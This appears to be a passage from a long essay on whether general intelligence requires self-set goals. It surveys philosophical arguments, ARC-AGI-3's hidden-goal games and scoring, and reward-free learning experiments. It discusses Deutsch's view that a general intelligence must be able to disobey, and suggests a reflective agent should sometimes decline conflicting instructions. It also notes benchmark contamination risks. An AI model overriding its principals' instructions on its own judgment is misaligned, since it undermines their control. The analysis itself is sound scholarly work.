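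Some items on Roitblat's list of 17 would wrongly count against human intelligence too, since nobody chooses how many neurons to be born with or which language to hear as a baby. The choice of problem is a better example because people do eventually make that choice themselves. But an analyst whose manager asks what their hospital is getting wrong could discover a problem nobody suspected and still be serving the manager's aim. His argument is therefore a better case for requiring an intelligence to find problems itself than for requiring it to set its own goals.

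### Jaeger's argument from living things

A more direct argument about goal-setting comes from biology. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) start from the uses an organism can find for the things around it. A brick can hold a door open, crack a nut or warm a bed, and nobody could list all its uses in advance. They infer that algorithms can't deal with such uses, that only organisms can exploit new ones, and that AI research in its current form can't achieve general intelligence. The first inference is open to question. A program can produce items without storing a list of them, just as a calculator multiplies without a table of every product. Roli and his co-authors could answer that multiplication follows a fixed rule and finding uses does not, but they would then need to show that no rule could generate uses well enough.

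Jaeger's later paper explains where an organism's goals come from. A living cell makes its own parts. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, the proteins fold properly only in the regulated fluid inside the cell, and a membrane built from those same products keeps that fluid regulated. Each process depends on the others. Biologists call this self-manufacture autopoiesis. Jaeger says the cell has a goal that nobody gave it, to stay alive, because it falls apart if it stops making itself. A program doesn't have to do anything to persist, since its owner can store it, erase it and load it again.

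His argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence includes setting and adjusting one's own goals.
2. A goal is a system's own only if it arises from that system's organisation, which requires the system to make and maintain itself.
3. Algorithms do not make or maintain themselves. People provide their instructions, objectives, data and computers.
4. Greater scale would not change this, and neither would a simulation of self-manufacture.
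5. Therefore, AI built on the present kind of algorithm will not be generally intelligent.

Jaeger calls the arrival of such an AI extremely unlikely, and predicts that any artificial general intelligence will come out of a biological laboratory.

Several of his critics deny that general intelligence includes setting goals. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) defines it as "work on command", which makes carrying out orders its whole purpose. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as three properties that a system can have separately, although so far only humans combine all three at a high level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also separates these properties, rating autonomy, generality and the complexity of an agent's goals on different scales. An agent reaches the top of the goal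 scale only if it can generate its own goals without limit.

Other critics dispute the contrast between organisms and algorithms. Roli and his co-authors said that an AI system's actions do not arise from the history of its internal organisation. A contributor to the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model has gigabytes of such history in the numbers it learned in training. The coin-collecting agent that learned to run to the right also poses a difficulty for Jaeger, because people supplied its reward but not that goal. However, the agent acquired the goal by accident, so it can hardly be said to have set the goal itself.

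Some also dispute the claim about simulation. Jaeger names the physicist David Deutsch among those who have speculated that every natural process is computable. If they are right, a program could have every property of living things that matters for agency. Jaeger concedes that researchers have long been able to produce self-manufacturing patterns inside computers, but he argues that a simulation leaves out the body. In a cell, the coded instructions build the machinery that reads them, while a computer keeps software and hardware apart. Whether this difference matters depends on whether setting a goal is more like rain, which a simulated storm does not produce, or like addition, which a simulated calculator does perform.

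The argument is weakest where it connects staying alive to setting goals. Jaeger says that natural agency requires no thought or intention, and that bacteria have it. The ability on Roitblat's list is much more demanding because it involves weighing aims and changing them. Jaeger also holds that nothing could matter to a system that was not struggling to survive, but people often adopt aims that do nothing for their survival. A hunger striker, for example, has a goal that is plainly her own and works directly against staying alive. Self-maintenance may explain how goals first appeared in nature, but it may not be necessary for every system that has them.

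Roitblat himself does not go as far as Jaeger. He thinks general intelligence may be achievable, given inventions that nobody can yet predict.

### Disobedience and self-generated tasks

Deutsch agrees with Jaeger that a general intelligence can't be confined to the goals it is given, but he thinks a computer program could be generally intelligent. He sees the ability to create new explanations as the distinguishing feature of general intelligence. No one can specify an explanation that nobody has thought of, so no one can train a system to produce it by rewarding the right output. Creating explanations also means criticising existing ideas, including those that instructions rest on. Deutsch concludes that a general intelligence must be able to disobey.

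If an astronomer's patron orders him to improve the tables of the planets by adding more circles to their paths around the Earth, and he can only obey, he will never suggest that the Earth goes round the Sun. This shows that he must be able to reject an instruction's assumptions, but not that he must be able to reject his patron's purpose, because a Sun-centred system might give the patron better tables. To reach that second conclusion, Deutsch must also claim that a mind able to criticise ideas about planets could not be prevented from criticising ideas about what is worth doing. That is plausible for people, who use the same powers of reasoning for both, but a machine might be brilliant at physics and never question its employer. A mind that is able to disobey may also not be inclined to, just as a soldier who could refuse an order may never have reason to.

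In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) propose a way to evaluate machines that includes initiative among its criteria. The test, named after the Chinese word for "general", would put an agent in a simulated world with physical objects and other agents, and check for five features: an unlimited range of tasks, tasks that the agent generates itself, values aligned with those of humans, an understanding of cause and effect, and some form of body. They argue that the range must be unlimited because if 100 tasks are not enough to make a system general, 101 will not be enough either.

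They define a task as a pair of sets of situations,

$$T = (\phi_{\text{initial}}, \phi_{\text{target}})$$

where $\phi_{\text{initial}}$ contains the situations in which the task can begin and $\phi_{\text{target}}$ those that count as finishing it. For clearing a table, many different arrangements of dirty cups belong to the first set and many tidy arrangements to the second. To generate its own task, an agent has to look at the situation it is in and work out a target.

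The main example is a household robot that comes across a crying baby. No one has trained it for this or told it what to do, and Peng and colleagues ask whether it will ignore the child. They also ask whether it would throw away a hundred-dollar bill fallen on the floor, or hand sharp scissors to a small child who asked for them. A good robot would pick up the bill and refuse to hand over the scissors.

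Peng and colleagues hold that values can make an agent "self-driven", even when people supply those values. An agent that prefers tidiness to mess, whatever its present task, has a reason to clear a table. Its designers give it such values by writing them down or by training it on human preferences, and separate systems constrain what it does. Peng and colleagues therefore reject Jaeger's requirement that a goal arise from self-manufacture.

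Comforting the baby doesn't clearly require a robot to set its own goals. Everyone in the house would want the robot to do it, so one that is good at inferring their wishes would do it too. The test would need cases in which the agent's own preferences and the household's wishes lead to different choices, which its designers want to prevent. Practical work has also lagged behind the proposal. A 2025 talk listed as ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark* presented TongTong, a simulated little girl "driven by her own value system". But *TongSIM* (2025), which describes a platform for this kind of testing, gives models their goals in ordinary language for a set of eight household tasks, including laying a table and packing luggage. Results on those tasks show how well a model carries out a goal, but not whether it would have come up with one.

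### An oracle that only answers

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, report almost unanimous agreement that a general AI's learning and actions are autonomous and goal-driven. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist) published a prominent dissent in *Nature* in February 2026. They answer yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, starting from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

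Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from behaviour, as people do with one another. In a summary for the University of California, Johnson describes three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation, expert performance such as an olympiad gold medal, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues judge that leading language models have reached the first two levels and that few humans reach the third.

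They accept that these models do not form independent goals or act without a prompt, but Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as replying that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They ask the reader to imagine the Oracle of Delphi as a system that answers accurately but only when consulted. They argue that such an oracle would be intelligent, so a language model can be too. Humans have both intelligence and autonomy, which makes the two easy to confuse. In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence.

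Will Conner, replying on Daily Nous, finds this argument hasty. He suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. He also objects that some of the article's examples show intelligence but not general intelligence. He says this about the disembodied aliens, but it applies equally to the oracle. Another commenter, Daniel Story, notes that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses some human abilities as an unfairly human standard. If deciding what to do next is a cognitive task, an oracle that never does it falls short of the article's own definition.

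But the oracle might be able to decide what to do next if someone asked it. A visitor could ask, "What should I have asked you?" and get an excellent reply. Or someone could write a short program that asks the oracle every minute what it would be best to do, and then does it. The combined system would respond to fires, floods and crying babies without waiting for a human. If it is generally intelligent and the oracle alone is not, the difference is a timer, and it would be odd for a timer to make a system intelligent. This is a good reason to agree with Chen and colleagues about acting unprompted. It is less decisive about goals, because an answer to "What would be best?" depends on some standard of what is good. The timer doesn't provide that standard, so it must come from the questioner, the oracle's training or the oracle's own reflection.

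A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) suggests that an AI system would have to represent its own actions as steps towards an end, which is more than giving answers but less than full autonomy. An experienced painter and a small child may make the same brush movements, but only the painter shows skill, because skill involves doing one thing in order to achieve another. The contributor sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not represent its actions this way. Someone else could still have chosen the end, as when a client commissions a portrait.

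Part of the dispute is about words. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) mainly objects to the question that Chen and colleagues ask, and notes that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Someone who wants a label for systems that can answer any question has no reason to require goal-setting, but someone asking whether a machine could replace the village doctor needs to know whether it would choose to investigate the well.

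### A table of every conversation

Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. He writes on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could handle any task that consists of typing and reading, but that nobody would call it intelligent. Roitblat traces the point to Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block imagined programmers who write out every sensible conversation of a certain length and store them all in a machine. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. The machine could pass the Turing test, but all the thinking happened when the programmers wrote the conversations.

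Nobody could build a system that stores a reply for every possible conversation. If a judge has 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, there are $1{,}000^{27} = 10^{81}$ possible sequences after only 27 turns, and the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant, because if an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour even in principle, intelligence does not consist in behaviour.

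He is right about the concept, but size does matter for judging an actual machine. A language model fits on a few computers, so it cannot contain Block's table and must produce most of its answers in some other way. That method need not be intelligent, and Maudlin thinks it isn't. He compares the situation to buying fruit in a town full of people who make imitation apples, where a glance, though normally enough, can't tell you that an apple grew on a tree. He argues that because we know how engineers build language models, we should ask for more than the behaviour that would satisfy us in a human.

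One contributor to Leiter Reports points to further evidence from studies of the mechanisms inside language models, including some mechanisms that pick up new patterns from the prompt in ways that would be hard to explain as blending remembered examples. These studies examine how a model gets its answers, which, under the table objection, its behaviour does not show.

The objection does not particularly support the view that intelligence requires setting one's own goals. If Block's programmers let the lookup table take the time of day as an input, it could announce without a prompt from a user that it had decided to learn the cello. It would then appear to set its own goals without having any.

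### What makes a goal one's own

Requiring a system to have its own goals leads to a regress, because a person's goals also come from somewhere. Evolution gave us hunger and an interest in other people's opinions, and parents, teachers and friends shaped many of our other goals. If a goal with an outside source can't be one's own, no human being has goals of their own. If it can, then training a machine to have a goal doesn't settle whether the goal belongs to the machine.

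Jaeger accepts that evolution shapes what organisms do. His objection to algorithms is that an outside agent imposes their purposes, whereas evolution is not an agent and has no purposes. This difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should decide who owns a goal. Suppose two sisters love music equally, one because she happened to be born that way and the other because their parents used genetic screening to choose a musical child. The second sister's love of music is as much her own as the first's.

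A more promising approach is to ask what part the goal now plays in the system. Harry Frankfurt's account of agency, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise, takes this approach. A dog eats when it is hungry, but a person can notice that she eats when she is anxious, wish that she didn't and make a rule for herself about dinner. Her wish to eat well is her own because she has considered it and endorses it, even if she got the idea from a magazine. It is hard to observe whether a machine endorses its goals in the same sense, but researchers can test for several signs of it.

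One test of whether a goal is a system's own is whether it stays stable across settings. Suppose an assistant says it cares about protecting wild birds. Testers could change the user, the language and the assistant's assigned character, then give it a task where birds are only indirectly relevant, such as choosing a site for a warehouse. If the concern disappears with the original prompt, it came from the prompt. Stability alone proves little, though, since a thermostat's target temperature is stable too.

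A thermostat cannot reconsider its setting, however, so testers could also check whether the assistant revises its goals on reflection. They might show it good evidence that its favourite conservation scheme harms birds, and see whether it changes both what it says and what it does. An assistant that merely wants to please would also change its mind, so the testers need to compare its response to a bad argument made just as insistently. If it changes a goal only when given good reasons, that goal is much more like a considered human aim. Deutsch's requirement is relevant here because an agent that has thought about its aims should sometimes decline an instruction that conflicts with them, and be able to explain why.

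Testers could check whether a system persists without prompting by withdrawing the request, interrupting the work and watching whether the system returns to it. If the harness, meaning the software around the model, keeps sending the message "continue" or feeds back yesterday's to-do list, the persistence may come from the harness rather than the model. Testers could help separate the two by putting a different model into the same harness or removing the list.

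It is also unclear what is supposed to persist. A contributor to Leiter Reports asks whether "it" refers to a model, a version of the model or a single conversation, and doubts there is any natural place to draw the line. If a thousand copies of a model are running and one adopts the goal of protecting birds, the goal might belong to that conversation and not to the model. Testers would have to say beforehand which they are examining.

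Training could produce a system that passed all these tests. A machine trained to value tidiness might keep that value across settings, give it up when shown a good reason, and clear the table without being asked. The goal would then be about as much its own as it would be for a person whose parents raised her to be tidy. Jaeger would still say the goal was not the machine's own, because the machine has no life to maintain, but he would have to explain what further difference that made to its intelligence.

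## Experiments that withhold the instructions

An experimenter can test goal inference by hiding a goal from a system and watching whether the system works it out. ARC-AGI-3 does this with 135 small video games. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says players get "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The benchmark was made by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, and reflects his view that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

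### What the player sees

Each ARC-AGI-3 game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reproduces the message that every language model gets at the start, which opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and then explains how to reply. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model receives the new grid as text and the level number after each move, but never its score.

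The player is therefore told only to win, and has to find out what winning means in each game, what the objects are and what the keys do. The main sign of success is that the level ends and another begins.

In a game with the code name cd82, the player sees a container of paint and, at the top left, a pattern. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the rules, from which one can trace how a good player might get through a level:

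1. The player presses the third key, and the container turns.
2. The player presses the fifth key, and the container pours paint, which changes the colour on one side.
3. After turning the container and pouring again, the player finds the new colour on a different side. The way the container faces decides where the paint goes.
4. The player now knows how the keys work but not what the paint is for. The pattern in the corner is a clue, because it might be a picture to copy.
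5. The player turns the container towards a side that doesn't match the pattern, pours, and carries on until everything matches. The level ends, which confirms the guess.

Eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 in ARC Prize's tests finished all six levels. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that the third key turned the container, and by its sixth it had detected the paint pouring. It never connected these facts with the pattern and scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went wrong earlier by treating the game as a sand simulation or a version of Flood-It, a colour-filling puzzle.

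### How ARC Prize built the games

Hiding a game's goal tests nothing if the player already knows the game, so ARC Prize set up a studio to invent new ones. Its designers could rely only on what they regard as basic human knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall, and that some things pursue goals. They ruled out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared games in pairs. Two games were probably too similar if a single program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

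The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To limit wins by luck, the designers tested the games with programs that pressed keys at random, aiming for these programs to beat each level in no more than 1 in 10,000 tries. They made exceptions for first levels, such as that of the game ls20, which random play wins once in 355 tries.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 back. It uses 55 of these, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. The grids have to pass through the developers' servers, so ARC Prize requires the developers to agree not to keep the data and accepts that some may leak over time. The other 55 are for a competition whose entrants run their systems offline. Scores on the public and semi-private sets are hard to compare. The 2026 paper describes the private games as much harder than the public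 ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes the semi-private games as easier.

### How people did

The paper reports that 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of participants as 458. They came for 90 minutes, earned at least $115 plus $5 for each game they solved, and saw each game only once. They received the same opening message as the models and, like the models, learned which actions were available. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

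ARC Prize bases its statement that humans score 100% on this rule. It means that each game can be solved by some untrained people, not that a typical person can solve every game. In the data for the public games, testers finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played the game r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35. OpenAI estimates from the same logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

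A forum commenter, momom2, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measures to get a striking result. That is a fair criticism of the contrast, but it matters less for whether players can infer the goal, because two untrained people winning is enough to show that a player can discover the goal from the game alone.

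### Scoring by the number of moves

A player can reach a hidden goal without inferring it. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (ARC Prize, 2025) describes a trial competition that ARC Prize held that year. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen and tried those first. It took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels, and it won them by trying so many things that some worked.

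The full test therefore scores a system by how few actions it needs. The measure, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), gives each completed level the score

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}$$

where $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline and $a$ is the number the system took. If the baseline is 20 actions and an agent takes 40, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is 0.25, or 25%. Squaring the ratio makes the penalty for wasted moves steeper, since a simple ratio would have given 50%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline, which is 100 actions on this level. A model that won on its hundredth action would score 4%.

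The ceiling of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for poor scores on several other levels. According to ARC Prize's documentation, 1.15 is the maximum score for a level, but the formula in the paper squares that number, which would allow about 1.32.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. Suppose the agent that took 40 actions did so on level four and matched the baseline on every other level. Its score for the game would be

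$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4(0.25) + 5}{15} = 0.8$$

If it had not finished level five, it could have scored at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it played the other levels. The overall score is the average across games.

The human baseline has changed once. At the launch in March 2026, the second-best player on each level set it. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median result among people who finished the level, because a single lucky run could set the old baseline. If only two people finish, the baseline is the slower one's result. ARC Prize estimated that its April changes, which also raised the ceiling from 1.0 to 1.15, added about half a percentage point to scores. That increase is as large as the best model's entire score at launch, though it would be trivial for a system scoring 60%.

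Neither baseline includes people who gave up on the level, so "human level" on this test means the performance of a typical successful player. Only moves affect the score, so a model can reason between them for any length of time without lowering it.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, ARC Prize announced that frontier AI had scored 0.26%, measured against the second-best player. The April version of the paper, which describes the median baseline, lists four leading models scoring between 0.10% and 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which followed in the spring, did no better.

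ARC Prize studied 160 records of those two models' games and found that a model could win a level with the wrong idea of how the game worked. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. That assumption was good enough for the first level, but the second required the player to match shapes and push them, and Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets to fill them in. The possibility of clearing an early level this way is a good reason to give later levels more weight.

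ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 1.5% in early June. Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on the semi-private games, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*. The last column lists the harness, the software around the model.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
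| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider's |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not listed |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not listed |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not listed |
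| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | Provider's |

ARC Prize's list gives one score per model without naming the harness. It shows the higher figure for GPT-6, so the autumn scores may not be comparable with those from before September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score came from the provider's harness.

Smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, although it solved 89% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series. Those puzzles include worked examples of the rule to be applied, which are part of a task specification. A model that uses such examples well may still struggle when it has to find the goal by exploring.

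Open-source systems also improved, despite having to run without internet access on limited hardware. The Duck, a system from Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won the first of ARC Prize's two interim rounds, which closed on 30 June. It used a small open model that wrote and ran short programs to investigate each game. The team found that tools they had designed by hand made it worse. The second- and third-placed entries used another small model to choose the next move from pictures of the board. Tufa Labs won the competition in December with 72.56%.

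*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents make a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules. They keep files of the rules they have confirmed, the ideas they have ruled out and any programs worth using again. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so whatever an agent learned about a game had to be in these files or in its recent context.

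### What a model remembers between moves

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ mostly because of memory. In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, OpenAI reported that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

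OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old material instead of losing it. With these settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between companies fair.

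ARC Prize now uses both approaches. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it decide what to note for later. The provider's harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long records. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives Astra's results at six reasoning-effort settings, three of which appear here.

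| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its memory intact than at the highest setting without it. The best run in the provider's harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. That is still about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt.

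The standard harness shows how models compare when each has to rely on its own notes, while the provider's harness shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. For judging goal inference, the provider's harness is closer to the conditions in which people took the test, because they had no notepad but could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard score is still informative, because deciding what will matter later is a useful skill, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard harness.

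Comparisons over time need to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the news site had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

Some harnesses preserve memory and also include their designers' strategies for the games. Researchers at Duke University wrote one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35. Part of the credit for such gains belongs to the people who wrote the harness.

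A system can also get the answers from another model. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 wrote. A player with a manual doesn't have to work out the game alone, so this result is closer to instruction following than to goal inference.

### How the players worked out the goal

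In the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to misunderstand how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. It had expected efficiency to separate people from machines even after machines could solve the games.

Astra's notes suggest that it understood the games rather than searching at random. It recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned, in a shorthand it invented as it went along. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write programs. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra built a route finder, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

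To see how people play without instructions, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked 64 people to think aloud as they played the public games. One player in tu93 guessed from how the maze looked that a green endpoint was the goal, before making the fourteenth move and before the game gave any confirmation. The player reached the endpoint after the twenty-third move.

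Of the rules they learned, people identified 4.0% before seeing them in action, compared with 7.3% to 11.3% for the language models in the study, which had help from specialised harnesses. Both groups also drew on other games. A person playing bp35 thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it and dropped the idea. One model compared a game to peg solitaire. Similar guesses had misled GPT-5.5 in the spring, so the improvement since then probably comes partly from models getting better at abandoning wrong guesses.

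Half of the successful human runs included a rough description of a rule, such as an enemy that "follows" the player, compared with 14.3% of the successful model runs. The models' records contained exact measurements, such as a list of the rows an enemy patrolled. People explored without a particular idea to test more often than the models did. These comparisons are tentative because speech and a model's written reasoning are different kinds of record, and because GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the classification. The researchers checked samples of the classifications and found few errors.

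### Inferring a goal and choosing one

The results are strong evidence that leading models can infer unstated goals in unfamiliar worlds. Models had beaten video games before, but with more help. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* and won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. *Pokémon FireRed* has been popular for two decades, and its characters tell the player where to go. The cards in *Slay the Spire 2* have their effects printed on them. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games that have no such guidance.

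However, developers may have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct code for the colours in the puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned it. A developer could likewise train a model on thousands of imitations of the 25 public games. ARC Prize tried to guard against this by making the hidden games different from the public ones, but no one can tell from a score how much a model has trained on similar games.

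Such practice would make the scores a poor measure of how efficiently a model learns, but it would weaken the claim about goal inference less. Someone who has played hundreds of video games will see how to win a new one more quickly, but still has to work out its goal.

Goals are also easier to infer in these games than in much of life. Each game has a fixed way to win, and the player knows there is one. When a guess is right, the level ends. An assistant alone with a shop's files gets no such signal when it correctly guesses what the owner wants, and the owner may want conflicting things. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't establish that a model would do well in the shop.

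The test measures goal inference rather than goal-setting. In its paper, ARC Prize lists "Goal-Setting" among the four abilities the games require, and says that the player must decide what to aim for using "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". But the designers have already decided what counts as winning, and the opening message includes an instruction to win. A player of cd82 that ignored the pattern in the corner and painted its own design would be setting its own goal, but it would score zero.

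ARC Prize calls Astra's performance a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It describes the test as having a "tightly bounded scope and format" and "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals", unlike the real world. For its next tests, it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

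## Experiments that withhold or change the reward

ARC-AGI-3 does not tell players the goal of each game, but they can tell when they have reached it because the level ends. Psychologists working with rats removed the reward altogether to find out what the animals learn without one. In other experiments, they spoiled the reward after the rats had learned to work for it, to find out whether the rats acted for the reward or out of habit. Researchers now ask similar questions about language models.

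### Learning a maze without food

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment on hungry rats that ran through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found it only from day 11 onwards. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* reproduces the 22 days of results.

Many psychologists of the time accepted Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which says that reward strengthens the actions leading to it. If learning depended on reward, the third group should have started learning on day 11 and improved gradually, as the rats that found food every day had. Instead, its errors fell sharply on day 12. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well that day as those rats. The rats that never found food kept making many errors, so practice alone doesn't explain the sudden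 improvement.

One meal could hardly have taught the rats the whole route. Tolman concluded that they had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze as they wandered, but had no reason to use it until there was food to reach. He called this latent learning. However, a rat may find a run rewarding even without food, for example because it is relieved to leave the maze. The experiment therefore shows only that the rats learned without the reward the experimenters controlled, and an experiment on a machine can show no more than that.

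### Spoiling the food

A rat that gets food by pressing a lever may press it because it wants the food or out of habit. It behaves the same way in both cases as long as the food is appealing. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished between these explanations by making the food unappealing to the rat.

Researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then gave some of the rats the pellets together with an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill, until they lost their taste for the pellets. In a comparison group, the illness was not paired with the pellets. Finally, both groups got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. Otherwise, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant.

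The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less. They must have known that pressing produced pellets and taken into account that they no longer wanted them. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing for food they had come to dislike. An action can therefore begin as a way of getting something and become a habit, and an observer could not detect the change by watching a rat press for food it likes.

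### Exploring first and learning the task later

A machine version of the maze experiment lets a system explore a world that gives no reward, and then sets it a task there. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, call their version WorldTest and describe each test as

$$\tau(\mathcal{M}, \xi) = (\mathcal{M}', R, H)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the world the player explored, $\tau$ is the type of test, and $\xi$ is the details of the test. The researchers draw $\xi$ only after the player has finished exploring. The result is an altered world $\mathcal{M}'$, a scoring rule $R$ and a number of steps $H$.

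Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, some of which simulate things like growing plants or building sandcastles. Each world comes with three tests, for a total of 129:

- In masked-frame prediction, the player watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the missing piece of the last picture from six options.
- In change detection, one of the world's rules changes partway through, and the player has to say when.
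- In planning, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Suppose a player notices while exploring, without having been told to pay attention to plants, that a plant grows one square each time she waters it. She could later use this to work out the height of a hidden plant, to spot when watering stops working, or to grow a hedge of a certain shape.

The task is only partly a surprise, however. Tolman and Honzik's rats had no hint of what was coming, but players know before they explore which of the three types of test they will face, so someone expecting change detection can concentrate on how things normally behave.

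People scored 90.2%, compared with 27.5% for OpenAI's o3, the best of five models from 2025. Twenty of the 517 participants tried each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores to represent a keen participant rather than an average one. If five people solved a problem and the other 15 scored zero, the human score for that problem would be 100%. Each model had only one attempt.

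Warrier and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.6 on AutumnBench, where it scored 39.9% overall. It scored 55.8% on planning, 44.2% on masked frames (guessing would score about 17%) and 19.8% on change detection. Opus 4.6 also scored only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, which newer models have solved, so its AutumnBench result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

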